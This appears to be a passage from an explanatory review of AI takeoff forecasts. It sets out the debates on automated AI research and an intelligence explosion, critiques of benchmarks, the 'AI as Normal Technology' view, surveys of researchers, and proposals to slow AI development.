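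He accepts that the loop could exist, but doubts that AI can keep finding enormous gains from a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. In earlier work on computer chess, he and his colleagues estimated software returns below 1, which would make the loop slow down. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably become fully automatic in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate sharply. He expects AI's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly as that happens.

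Erdil still expects rapid improvement. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 calls for a serious plan. So although their forecasts differ greatly, the difference matters less for deciding whether to prepare.

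In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the data behind the forecasts, arguing that records of AI's performance inside OpenAI and Google show much less ability than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark over the messy tasks found in real work.

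Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released comparable records, while the AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. They are also describing different kinds of work, since METR's main result concerns well-specified tasks. Both could be right if AI has improved very quickly at tasks that are easy to check and much more slowly at the rest. They would still need to settle whether a software loop can run on the easily checked tasks alone.

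#### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will spread over decades and that people can stay in control. They call AI "normal" in this sense, but still consider it important and compare it to electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. A better model speeds up only the first step. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals will likewise need evidence that an AI is safe before they let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks exaggerate progress, because an AI that passes the bar exam still can't do most of a lawyer's daily work.

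They doubt that superintelligence would simply overpower people, because an AI can be capable of doing something without having the power to do it. Companies can limit what an AI can access, monitor it and require human approval. Their forecast is closer to Barnett's "no takeoff" than to Christiano's slow takeoff, as defined earlier.

This argument is strongest where a mistake could harm people and regulators have to give permission, and weakest inside AI companies, which can adopt a better coding agent the day they finish it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that some observers think the use of AI in AI research is the beginning of a feedback loop, while others compare it to earlier tools such as modern programming languages. METR's doubling is more than one would expect from an ordinary tool, but better tools could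 produce a large one-off gain without a runaway loop.

Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed with several of the people behind AI 2027 that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They still disagreed about how likely such near-term AGI was.

### What do surveys show?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report interviews with 25 leading researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research. The other two disliked the term. In 16 interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. The claim, drawn from this paper, that all but two think automated AI research could cause an intelligence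 explosion overstates these findings.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Field and colleagues sought out people who disagreed, but the sample wasn't random, and someone who had never thought about an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be invited or to accept.

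The interviews are more useful for showing why researchers disagree. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that such companies attract believers and have to impress investors. Academics who take the idea seriously, though, may look like cranks to their colleagues. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI companies or governments to keep the systems most capable of AI research increasingly to themselves. If that happens, research could accelerate a great deal before people elsewhere in the economy notice.

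AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group, researchers who publish at major machine-learning conferences. It presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be right. In 2016, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about an even chance and half thought it unlikely. Answers were similar in 2023. The median respondent in 2016 also gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of outperforming them at every task, and a 50% chance that it would do so within thirty years.

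Machine-learning researchers have been divided about an intelligence explosion for a decade, and most haven't expected one within two years of human-level AI. These surveys are better evidence about the field as a whole than the 25 interviews are. But even the 2023 survey came before coding agents did much AI research, and many respondents had probably never studied takeoff.

A survey that asks only when AGI will arrive reveals little about takeoff. Suppose the survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could automate all AI research would not meet this definition if it were a mediocre therapist or diplomat. Experts could therefore give a late date for AGI and still expect an explosion in AI research well before then.

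Surveys about takeoff should ask how quickly AI would improve after reaching a given milestone. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot study. They asked participants to imagine that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times faster. Only eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, took part, too few to represent either group. A larger version would be much more informative about takeoff than another survey of AGI dates.

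### Calls to slow down

Many of the people who expect a fast takeoff soon want developers to slow down. Christiano recommends that companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He worries that a company might build a dangerous AI and decide to pause, but then a rival could steal a copy and keep going, making it too risky for the first company to stay paused. Slowing down earlier would give companies time to improve their security, which a later pause might not.

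The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the leading Western AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Chan and colleagues make the more limited proposal that governments collect information on how far companies have automated AI research and develop ways to slow it if necessary. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

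Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which is consistent with giving an explosion a much lower probability than Kokotajlo does. But someone with Erdil's odds could still support a pause if its downsides were small, and someone with Kokotajlo's could oppose one for fear that a less careful developer would take the lead.

A slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to check. Christiano's one-in-three estimate and the AI Futures Project's 2027 date are both conditional on developers not deliberately slowing down. If developers do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters may have been wrong about the technology, or the slowdown may have delayed it. Data on how much AI was speeding up research before the slowdown would help distinguish these explanations.
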